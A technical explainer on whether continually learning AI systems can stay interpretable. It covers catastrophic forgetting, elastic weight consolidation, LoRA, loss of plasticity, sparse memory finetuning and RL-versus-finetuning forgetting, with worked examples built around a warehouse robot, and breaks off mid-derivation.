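# Continual learning and interpretable world models: can a system that keeps learning stay readable?

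## What continual learning, world models and interpretability mean

In continual learning, an AI system receives lasting updates from experience after people start using it. Most AI systems learn only before release. Engineers train a model, fix its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and ship it. Anyone who works out what a fixed model has learned can rely on the answer for as long as the model stays in service. If the system keeps learning, the version someone examined on Monday may differ from the one in use on Friday. A world model is whatever in a system predicts how its environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained models, and its question here is whether people can still read, check and correct what a system that keeps learning has learned about its environment.

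Suppose a robot carries boxes around a warehouse, and in its first weeks it learns that the door to the loading bay opens when the light above it is green. A month later an electrician rewires the controller so that the door opens on red instead of green. The robot has to learn the new rule without forgetting the rest of what it knows about the building, and the warehouse manager would like to see what the robot now expects the door to do.

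### Learning after release

Continual learning has no settled meaning. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, remark on how many definitions are in circulation. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) applies the term to a model's whole life, from continued pre-training by the developer to the loop that runs after release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, adopt a definition that Abel and colleagues gave in 2023 for reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. It applies to problems rather than systems, and a problem is continual if "the best agents never stop learning". An agent searches through a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and a continual learner never settles on one for good. A network settles if its training steps shrink to zero,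 but not if they stay above zero. Checkers, which researchers have solved completely, needs no continual learner, because an agent that has the perfect policy has nothing left to search for.

Lasting updates during use are what matter for readability, and periodic retraining is one of two borderline cases. In the usual arrangement, which Behdin and colleagues call train-then-fix, performance declines as the world drifts away from the training data, until it falls below a threshold that human experts have set and a new round of training restores it. Lyft's 2021 system for matching drivers with riders instead updated its estimates from the outcomes of its own matches as they came in. Behdin and colleagues concede that the boundary is blurred, since retraining that the system itself triggers is also a continual learning rule. They also count Cursor Tab, a code-completion product that uses people's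 reactions to train a new model every hour and a half to two hours, although each version is technically a fresh release. For someone trying to read the model, the time between updates probably matters more than whether they count as continual learning, because an inspection that takes a week is good enough for a model that changes once a year but useless for one that changes every few hours.

Learning within one session is the other borderline case. A large language model that sees three worked examples in its prompt will often solve a fourth, but its weights don't change and the effect ends with the session. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts such in-context learning as continual learning only when the context, or a memory behind it, carries the experience into later work. A robot that notices in the morning that the light works the other way round,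 but has to find out again after a midday restart, has adapted without learning anything that lasts.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that few AI systems learn on their own because human experts manage the learning from outside. The experts choose the model's data, objectives and training schedule, and when they stop, the model has no means of learning. The paper names three obstacles to changing this: research on learning by observation and research on learning by action have developed separately, people rather than the system decide when to switch between the two kinds of learning, and nobody has an effective method for building an integrated learner at scale.

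Their verdict that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" is truer of most released models' weights than of whole systems, many of which now keep notes. Zhao and colleagues tested 17 such systems, with frozen weights but retained notes and skills, on 120 professional tasks, each with five successive levels. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels even with feedback and a second try. But that score reflects the ability a system already had as well as what it learned. An agent that fails the first level never reaches the later ones, where its experience would help, and without the second try even the best system passed at most one level on 61 of the 120 tasks.

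### Where an update can go

Zhao and colleagues put every kind of continual learning into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything lasting that the system keeps outside its weights, e for the experience available at step n, and U for the rule that turns experience into changes. In a frozen model θ stays constant and all learning goes into s. For a system built around a language model, s covers several quite different places, so that a lesson about the door could end up in any of five:

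- The weights. Further training shifts a very large number of values slightly, and the door rule ends up spread across them, mixed in with everything else the network has learned.
- The context, meaning the text and data in front of the model at the moment it acts. A line such as "loading bay: go on red" lasts only if something puts it back at the start of the next session.
- A memory store, which the system searches for relevant entries. The entries may be sentences, which a person can read, or lists of numbers, which a person cannot.
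- The surrounding program, often called a harness or scaffold: ordinary code that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its outputs. An update might add a check of the light before the robot sets off.
- The tools the model can call, for instance a routine that waits for red and then drives through.

The same lesson can be stored in two of these places, and the copies can conflict. If the memory store holds "go on red" while a month of training has shifted the weights towards "go on green", reading the store gives a wrong idea of what the robot will do. The places also need different maintenance. For robots in long service, *Physical AI* (2026) separates changes that a context update can handle from those that need new parameters or full retraining. It recommends version control and regression tests (repeat runs of old tests to catch new faults) wherever learning alters the parameters.

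### World models, explicit and implicit

The usual way to write a world model down is as a transition function:

s′ = f(s, a)

The letter s now means the state of the environment, a means the action, and s′ means the next state. With the robot in front of the loading-bay door, the light green and the action "drive forward", f used to return "robot in the loading bay". After the rewiring, the correct value for the same input is "robot stopped at a shut door". *WoW* (2025) gives the function in this deterministic form, with the agent's current plan as a third input. Real doors sometimes jam, so most authors prefer probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), such as 0.98 for getting through and 0.02 for getting stuck. A robot also sees only part of its surroundings, so it has to estimate s from its sensors before it can predict s′.

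*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what the term "world model" covers and describes two overlapping uses. Some researchers treat a world model chiefly as a means of understanding, a compact account of the things and causes in a situation. Others treat it chiefly as a means of prediction and judge it by how well it predicts what happens next. The difference matters for readability because, as the team points out, a model built for prediction can be less interpretable as long as its forecasts are accurate and controllable. The team puts understanding first. It also expects static models to struggle with physical systems, which keep changing and whose most important events, such as rare faults, may never appear in the training data.

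World models can also be divided into explicit and implicit ones. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls a model explicit if it includes a transition function that one can query directly with a state and an action to get a predicted state. An implicit model has no such separate part, and its predictive knowledge lies somewhere in the representations or the policy. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026) instead reserves "explicit" for simulators that people write by hand and classes learned neural models as implicit. A learned dynamics network would therefore be explicit under Oh's definition but implicit under this one. Even a network that counts as explicit may be unreadable. One can query it to find out what happens if the robot drives forward on green, but the rule is not written out in its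 weights, and nobody can query it for every possible state.

Some researchers doubt that an agent needs a stored model at all. Rafiee and Sutton side with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, for whom "the world is its own best model": an agent that keeps looking has fresher information than any internal copy could give it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a mathematical reply. They present an agent with pairs of goals that exclude each other and record which one it pursues. A competent agent tends to pick the goal it is likelier to reach, so its choices reveal how probable it treats each transition as being, and enough choices yield an estimate of P. The error is at most

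√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the length of the longest chain of sub-goals the agent can handle and δ limits how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For a transition with a probability of one half, and an agent that never falls short on chains of 51 sub-goals, the estimate is off by no more than 0.1. Brooks's view survives for short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with only immediate goals need contain no world model, which fits a robot that drives up to the door and tries it. A robot that plans a route through several doors is another matter.

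The proof shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that transition probabilities never change. The electrician's rewiring changes them, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the robot's policy in the days afterward.

### Three tests of interpretability

A world model is interpretable if a person can read what it claims, confirm that those claims drive behaviour, and correct them. A model can fail any one of these tests and still pass the other two. Suppose the robot keeps a text file with the line "the loading-bay door opens on green", which anyone can read. The manager can test whether the line drives behaviour by deleting it, or changing "green" to "blue", and watching what the robot does. If the robot behaves exactly as before, some other mechanism is driving it. The line may still be accurate, but it won't help predict the robot's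 behaviour once it no longer matches that mechanism. Correction is a stricter test. After the manager writes "red" into the file, the robot should go on red at this door and treat the other doors and the charging dock as it did before.

The middle test is the one most easily skipped, since a readable sentence looks like an explanation whether or not anything depends on it.

### Features, superposition and probes

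If the world model is implicit, we have to read it from the network itself. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of d numbers is a vector in a d-dimensional space. A feature is a concept or pattern that the network represents, and much interpretability research assumes that a feature is a direction in this space. If v is the direction for "the light is green" and h is the activation vector, then the dot product v·h should be large when the robot's camera shows a green light and near zero when it does not. This assumption has been useful, but it may not hold for every concept.

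A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent many more concepts than that. It can do so by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. A simple example has three features in a flat plane, with unit-length directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two directions is cos 120° = −0.5, so when the second feature is fully present and the other two are absent, a reading of the first gives −0.5 instead of 0. In thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller, and because most concepts are absent from any given input, the errors seldom pile up. But features in superposition share the same numbers, so training that changes one feature can disturb unrelated ones. This is much of the reason it is hard to limit a weight update to one thing the network has learned.

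A probe is a small model that someone trains to read a chosen quantity from the activations, and a linear probe is the simplest sort. To build one for the light, an engineer holds the network fixed, runs several thousand camera images through it, records h for each, and labels each image green or red. The engineer then fits a direction w and an offset b so that

p(green) = σ(w·h + b)

matches the labels, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and checks the fit on images that the probe has not seen. High accuracy shows that the colour is present in the activations in a simple form. It does not show that the network makes any use of it. To test that, the engineer shifts h along w, from the green side to the red, and watches whether the robot acts as though the light had changed.

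Richens and colleagues describe this combination as the standard way to find an implicit world model, but they have two reservations. When a probe is trained on human labels, it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network, the probe, or both together. Using an intervention to prove that a world model exists also risks circular reasoning, because expecting consistent behaviour after the intervention already assumes something like a causal world model.

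They add that probes may need refitting after a weight update. If further training rotates the direction for "green" by 60 degrees, a probe aimed along the old direction picks up half the signal, since cos 60° = 0.5. At 90 degrees it picks up none, though the network may still distinguish green from red as well as before. So when a probe stops working, the network may have lost the knowledge or may now represent it along a different direction.

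A probe that still works can also mislead. The colour of the light is part of the state s, while the rule about the door is part of f. After the rewiring, a probe for colour may still work perfectly even though the network now predicts the opposite outcome when the light is green. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction, using "world model" only for something that approximates the transition function and not for a representation of the state alone.

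### Forgetting and revision

When a system learns something new, it can forget old knowledge that is still true or revise old knowledge that is now false. If the robot learns the new rule for the loading-bay door and can no longer find its charging dock, it has forgotten. In neural networks such losses can be abrupt and large, and researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If the robot replaces "green opens the loading bay" with the new rule and keeps the rest of its knowledge, it has revised. If it starts waiting for red at every door in the building, it has done both, because it has corrected the rule for the loading bay but lost the rules that were still right for the other doors.

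A drop in the score on an old test doesn't show whether a system has forgotten something or correctly revised it. If last month's test marks "go on green" as the right answer for the loading bay, a robot that has revised properly will fail that question, while one that has learned nothing will pass. Some of the remedies for forgetting also miss this distinction. Experience replay, which means training again on stored or generated past data, protects old skills, but here it would retrain the robot on a month of recordings in which going on green is correct. Zhao and colleagues come close to the distinction when they define continual learning as preserving *useful* prior knowledge. But somebody still has to decide which knowledge is useful, and for that they need to be able to see what the system knows.

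The robot also needs a way to decide that a rule has become false, since one failure at a green light might be a jam. If the door jams at random 2% of the time, the chance of three jams in a row is 8 in a million, so after three failures a changed rule is a much more likely explanation. The robot could also try the door on red. Rafiee and Sutton make a related point with an example from Goddu and colleagues. A system that has learned a traffic light's sequence can predict the next colour but has no way to work out what to do when the light malfunctions, whereas an agent that can intervene and explore can find out.

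A revised model can also keep the old rule. "The door opened on green until the rewiring" remains true, and the manager may want it on record when reading last month's logs. If the state s includes the version of the door controller, a single function f can hold both rules without contradiction, and the earlier f was incomplete rather than false. Some changes don't require changing f at all. Behdin and colleagues list changing goals among the reasons to keep learning, and if speed becomes more important than battery life in the warehouse, the robot should behave differently even though every door works as before.

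Anyone who wants to know whether a learning system remains readable can put four questions to it:

1. Where does it store new knowledge: in weights, context, a memory store, the surrounding program or tools?
2. What happens to the old knowledge, both the part that is still true and the part that is now false?
3. Can a person read the current model, confirm that it drives behaviour, and correct it?
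4. Does that reading survive the next update, or does someone have to start again?

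## A network trained on one task after another

A system that stores new knowledge in its weights can lose old knowledge even when the two don't conflict. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add. They first trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it answered all of them correctly. Then they trained it only on the 17 that include a 2, testing it on both sets along the way. The network learned the second set readily, but after a single round of training on it, the network could no longer answer the first. Its output for a problem from the first set was often closer to the pattern for a wrong number than to the right one. Its performance at first got worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets.

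People forget too, so McCloskey and Cohen also repeated a 1959 memory study with a network. Volunteers in that study had learned a list of paired items, then a second list that paired the same cues with new items. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still recalled about half of the first, while the network recalled almost none of it. McCloskey and Cohen changed the network's size and learning rate, trained it for longer on the first list and froze some of its connections, but none of this helped enough. When they mixed the two lists together during training, however, the network easily learned both. It therefore had enough capacity for both lists, and it forgot the first because it learned them in sequence.

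### Why new training overwrites old

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes the weights in small steps:

θ ← θ − η∇L_B(θ)

Here L_B is the loss, or total error, on the current task B, ∇L_B is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. The formula has no term for the earlier task A.

A made-up network with two weights is enough to show the damage. Suppose training on task A has left both weights at 1, and the loss on A near that point is

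L_A = ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²]

so task A depends heavily on θ₁ and hardly at all on θ₂. Task B only needs the two weights to add up to 4, with L_B = ½(θ₁ + θ₂ − 4)². The pair (1, 3) would solve B and raise the loss on A to just 0.2. But the slope of L_B is the same for both weights, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at (2, 2). B is now perfect and the loss on A is 5.05.

The damage would vanish if each task had its own weights, as each entry in a lookup table has its own row. Adding a row leaves the others unchanged, but the table has no output for an input it doesn't contain. Networks generalise because many inputs share the same weights, but this sharing also means that training on one task can disturb what the network learned from another. A network has to change easily enough to learn new tasks while resisting change enough to retain old ones, a tension researchers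 call the stability-plasticity dilemma.

### Replaying old data

Experience replay, which mixes old examples into the new data, is the most direct remedy. The network then minimises the error on both tasks at once without any special mechanism, as it did when McCloskey and Cohen mixed their lists.

Replaying old data takes storage and repeated training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, point out that the amount of stored data grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that a language model has to rehearse more and more text as it gains experience. They also note that it is hard to decide what to replay because developers now train models in several rounds, each with its own data and purpose. The old data may also be private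 or no longer available. Pseudo-rehearsal, which Anthony Robins proposed in 1995, saves storage by training the network on generated stand-ins for the old examples, but these preserve only what the generator got right.

Replay doesn't strictly require labeled task boundaries, since a system can keep a sample of all the data it receives.

### Protecting important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to get the benefit of replay without keeping the data. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

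L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is again the error on task B. θ*_A,i is the value that weight i had when training on A ended, so the squared bracket measures how far the weight has since moved. Fᵢ is the importance of that weight to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

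The importance Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information. For each example from task A, we measure how sharply the log-probability of the network's answer changes when weight i changes slightly, and square the result. Fᵢ is the average of these squares. Near the end of training on A, Fᵢ also approximates the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the loss rises when the weight moves.

The penalty can be justified using Bayes' rule. The probability distribution over the weights given task A's data contains all the information from that data about the weights, and it can serve as the starting point for task B. The exact distribution is too complicated to compute, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*_A,i and narrower where Fᵢ is large. Taking the negative logarithm of these curves gives the quadratic penalty. The approximation treats the weights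 separately, so it misses cases in which two weights matter only in combination.

In the two-weight example, F₁ = 10 and F₂ = 0.1. The table compares four ways of training on task B, all starting from (1, 1).

| Training on task B | θ₁ | θ₂ | Sum (B needs 4) | Loss on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.05 |
| Equal springs, F = 10 for both, λ = 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 0.14 |
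| EWC, λ = 1 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 3.82 | 0.16 |
| EWC, λ = 100 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 2.18 | 0.002 |

Equal springs protect A but leave B mostly unlearned. EWC with λ = 1 protects A about as well and nearly solves B, because training moves the weight that A hardly uses. With λ = 100 the network barely learns B, so the engineer still has to balance keeping A against learning B by choosing λ. In this example the penalty with λ = 1 is exactly L_A, so the result is the same as training on both tasks together. In a real network the penalty matches L_A only near the old weights.

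Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. For each new task they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, so that the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every weight in place equally strongly preserved the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained an agent on sets of ten Atari games, scoring each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1 out of 10, while the agent with EWC learned to play several games. The EWC agent also had other help, including short-term replay and a few weights reserved for each game. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also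 titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting on digit tasks, along with slightly slower learning of new ones.

EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, an old value and an importance. This storage need not grow with the number of tasks, because a sum of quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic. But the network's capacity for new tasks shrinks, since each finished task makes more weights hard to change. The method also requires a signal that a task has ended, so that it can record the weights at that moment. The Atari agent detected the switches between games on its own and did almost as well as one given the correct labels, but games are easy to tell apart, whereas a warehouse that changes a little every week has no such clear boundaries.

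EWC also protects false beliefs. If the robot relied heavily on "green opens the loading bay", the weights behind that rule have a high Fᵢ, so EWC resists changing them even when the change would correct the rule.

### Separate parameters for each task

Developers can also give each task its own weights and freeze the rest. Training on a new task then doesn't overwrite the old one, and a person who has studied the frozen weights can keep relying on that work. Some early systems added a new block of units for each task. With language models, developers more often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers to train, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

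Storage grows slowly with each task, and something must choose the right set of weights for each input. This is easy when the user selects the task but hard when a robot encounters a situation that belongs to two tasks. Separate weights also prevent later training from improving earlier skills. Small additions have limited capacity, too. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes LoRA as adequate for small updates but not for large changes of skill.

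LoRA isolates tasks only if each one has its own adapter. If a single adapter keeps training on new data, it affects every input, and the new training overwrites what the adapter learned before.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can get worse at learning new tasks even if it still performs perfectly on old ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) call this decline "loss of plasticity". To separate it from forgetting, they measured only how well a network learned each new task.

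The main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, with 1,200 training images and 200 test images. The thousand classes allow about half a million such pairs, so the sequence of tasks could be long without the tasks getting harder on average. Networks trained in the ordinary way were up to 88% correct on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, which effectively has no hidden layers and can draw only simple boundaries between classes.

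In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five classes of image, then added five more at a time up to 100. All the old images stayed available, so forgetting couldn't explain a decline. At each stage, they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to reduce accuracy, and at 100 classes the continuing network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

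The results for a simulated four-legged robot are more worrying for anyone who wants to leave a learning system running. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO performed well until the first change and then got steadily worse. In another run with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode. Most of the networks' units had gone dormant, meaning that they almost never produced any output, and many of the active ones did much the same thing as each other. Some popular training aids, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse. A penalty that keeps weights small often reduced it.

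Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful units while ordinary training goes on. Each hidden unit has a utility score u, which the algorithm updates at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over the sizes of its outgoing weights. A unit with output 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 at that step. When a replacement is due, the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that it has no effect until training finds a use for it. A new unit would have a score of zero and be the next to go, so the algorithm protects it for a set number of updates. Replacements are rare. In the 100-class experiment, a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001 lost one unit about every 200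 updates. This was enough to remove the loss of plasticity in that experiment.

Continual backpropagation does not solve forgetting, and EWC may make plasticity worse because it makes weights harder to change. It is also unclear how much of this applies to large language models, which Dohare and colleagues consider too expensive to study systematically because a single training run costs millions of dollars. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports, with theory and experiments, that deep networks made only of linear layers keep their plasticity. The nonlinearity that makes a network expressive therefore seems to contribute to the loss of plasticity.

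### Updating a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues looked for a compromise between sharing weights across tasks and giving each task its own set. In an ordinary language model, a feedforward layer uses all its weights to process every token (a word or piece of a word). They replaced one such layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both lists of numbers that training can adjust. For each token, the layer does four lookups, each of which finds the 32 keys that best match the current activations. It then passes on a weighted mixture of the matching slots' values.

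Training only the slots that a new fact touches turned out not to be enough, because some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore give each slot a score borrowed from document search:

(share of this batch's lookups) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose a slot receives 40 of 10,000 lookups and is used in 4 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.004 × ln(1001/5), or about 0.021. A slot that receives 400 lookups but is used in every ordinary batch scores 0.04 × ln 1 = 0, despite having ten times as many lookups. In the experiment on single facts, the method updated the 500 slots with the highest scores and froze everything else.

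The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, using the F1 score, which rewards overlap with the correct answer. The score fell by 89% after full finetuning (further training of all the weights), by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned at least as many of the new facts. Each method used the optimiser that suited it best, and a simpler optimiser reduced forgetting for the sparse method. But the sparse method also forgot less than the other two when all three used the same optimiser. It needs no task boundaries, but it does need a model with memory layers and a sample of text that represents what the model should keep.

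It also changes fewer parameters than ordinary finetuning. In one example, the network had to learn that the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. The question and all the training paraphrases had 169 slots in common, and updating 25 slots was enough for a correct answer. An engineer could list the slots that a lesson changed and perhaps restore their old values. But the list wouldn't show what the changes mean, because each slot holds 1,024 unlabelled numbers.

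A later test gives the method qualified support. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced three ordinary layers of an existing half-billion-parameter model with memory layers. The swap damaged the model, so they had to retrain it on general instructions before it could learn anything new. With sparse updates, the model then learned trivia quickly and forgot little, while full finetuning made it worse at school mathematics. A different scoring rule for the slots helped on one set of questions but caused slightly more forgetting on another. The fully finetuned model also learned fairly little in the time available, so this comparison is weaker than Lin's. Neither group tested much beyond factual questions, which a model could also answer by looking up the facts in a database. Lin and colleagues name harder tasks and larger models as the next step.

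### Learning from the model's own answers

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training examples come from. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate answers supplied by someone else. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods using a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a simulated robot arm on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated older tests almost unchanged, whereas supervised finetuning lowered it as the model improved on the new task.

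Their explanation concerns how far the model's answers move. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the finetuned model π, averaged over questions from the *new* task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log[π₀(y) / π(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers y. Suppose the original model gives answer X 60% of the time, Y 10% and Z 30%, and both X and Y are correct. Reinforcement learning mostly removes Z and keeps the balance between X and Y, so the new probabilities might be 85%, 14% and 1%. The divergence is then 0.78. Supervised finetuning on data in which every answer is Y might give 1%, 98% and 1%, and the divergence is then 3.25. Both models are right 99% of the time, but the second is much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that on-policy training ends at the successful policy closest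 to the original.

In a toy experiment with images of digits and clothes, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would change the toy network least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So the choice of training answers preserves knowledge, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

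Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised finetuning, in tests on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They too attribute the difference to training on the model's own answers. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms penalize moving away from the original model, but removing this penalty made little difference in most of their tests. Models also forgot much less under supervised finetuning when they generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

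Later work supports the KL law less well than it supports the comparison. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate link between divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but on another, more divergence often went with less forgetting. Neither result is firm, because each combination of model and task had only six runs. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) nonetheless assumes the law to derive how much more a model forgets when it acts as its own teacher.

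Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They suspected that earlier experiments had used old or narrow datasets, which might already have been in the models' training data. They trained a model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Shenfeld and colleagues used, accuracy averaged 59% when each task was tested straight after training on it, and 48% when all five were tested at the end of the sequence. Accuracy fell from 70% to 56% with GSPO, a newer algorithm, and from 63% to 40% with supervised finetuning. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised finetuning, but losses of 11 and 14 points are hard to describe as minimal.

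Luo and colleagues argue that the divergence should be measured on questions from the old tasks, because the new ones are a reliable guide only when the two sets resemble each other. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

B √(HD / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. For rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and D = 0.0001, the limit is 0.1. At D = 0.01 it is 1, which rules nothing out. To keep D small without storing old data, they return to an idea close to EWC: penalise movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. This raised the final average to 67%, against 56% when they protected the same number of weights at random.

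### What a test score leaves open

Almost all of this evidence is scores on old tests. When the NaturalQuestions score falls by 89%, the facts may be gone from the weights, or they may still be there but no longer reach the output. Luo and colleagues cite work by Jin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning restored abilities that supervised finetuning had damaged. The abilities may have survived in some form, though the model could also have relearned them.

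Simple measurements of how much a network changes only partly predict how much it forgets. In the toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the total change in the weights accounted for 34% of the variation in forgetting, and the change in activations accounted for 52% to 55%. Scaling each weight's change by its Fisher importance, much as EWC does, raised the figure for weights to 58%. Some networks changed a great deal and forgot little, while others forgot after small changes. Shenfeld and colleagues write that "we still lack a mechanistic account" of why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older knowledge, and mention interference between representations and limited capacity as possible causes.

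A steady score is also weak evidence that a probe still works, because the probe can go out of date while the network's answers stay the same. Checking for this requires comparing the network's features before and after the update.

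## What forgetting does to the features inside a network

To tell lost knowledge from knowledge that no longer reaches the output, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, follow individual features through training. They assume that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of feature vectors:

a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present in the input x, and the vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer represents it. Training on a new task changes the weights and therefore these vectors. Masip and colleagues break each change into a rotation, which alters the vector's direction, and a scaling, which alters its length. In the warehouse robot, further training might rotate the vector for "the light is green", or shorten it until it hardly affects the activations.

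### Overlap and fading

Allocated capacity, a measure that Masip and colleagues take from earlier research on superposition, shows how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features in the layer, including feature i. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1² / (1² + 0²) = 1. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, each capacity is 1 / (1 + 0.36), or about 0.74. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane each have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.67. Their capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions they share.

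A feature can lose capacity through overlap, when its vector rotates towards another one. In the example, rotating from a right angle to a cosine of 0.6 reduces the capacity of both features by about a quarter. A feature can also lose capacity through fading, when its vector gets shorter. If the first of the two overlapping vectors shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls from 0.74 to 0.41, while the second's rises to 0.92. Growth in one feature can therefore reduce the capacity of another that has not changed. Fading reduces capacity only where vectors overlap, though a feature whose vector shrinks to zero is lost even without overlap.

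Masip and colleagues argue that later layers cannot repair a loss of capacity, because any linear readout of the feature now also picks up some of its neighbours. This is roughly right for a network in superposition, which has more features than dimensions, but too strong for two features in a plane. If the cosine between their vectors is 0.6, a readout at right angles to the second vector still recovers the first feature exactly, although it must be 25% longer than before and magnifies any noise by the same amount. A third feature in the plane rules this out, because no direction in a plane is at right angles to two vectors that lie along different lines.

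### Readout misalignment

Masip and colleagues model the later layers as reading a feature with a vector r, chosen so that r·a(x) approximates fᵢ(x). If training rotates a feature of length 1 by 60 degrees but r stays fixed, the readout keeps only half its former signal, as an outdated probe would. If the feature has kept its full capacity, rotating r by the same 60 degrees restores the signal completely. Similarly, if the feature's length grows from 1 to 1.4, the old readout is 40% too large until r is rescaled.

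Misalignment can affect every feature in a layer without any loss of capacity. If all the feature vectors rotate together, the angles between them and their capacities stay the same, but every old readout no longer lines up with the features it reads. Training on a new task doesn't correct this when each task has its own output layer, because the error on the new task doesn't depend on the old task's readout.

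### The feature-reader model

To work out when these changes happen, Masip and colleagues study a toy network that they call the feature-reader model. Its inputs are the feature activations themselves, so nobody has to discover what the features are. The network represents them as vectors in a smaller space, and a readout w turns the result into a prediction:

ŷ(x) = w · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) φᵢ

Each task has its own readout, while all tasks share the feature vectors. When the network trains on task B by gradient descent, the average change in a feature vector at each step is

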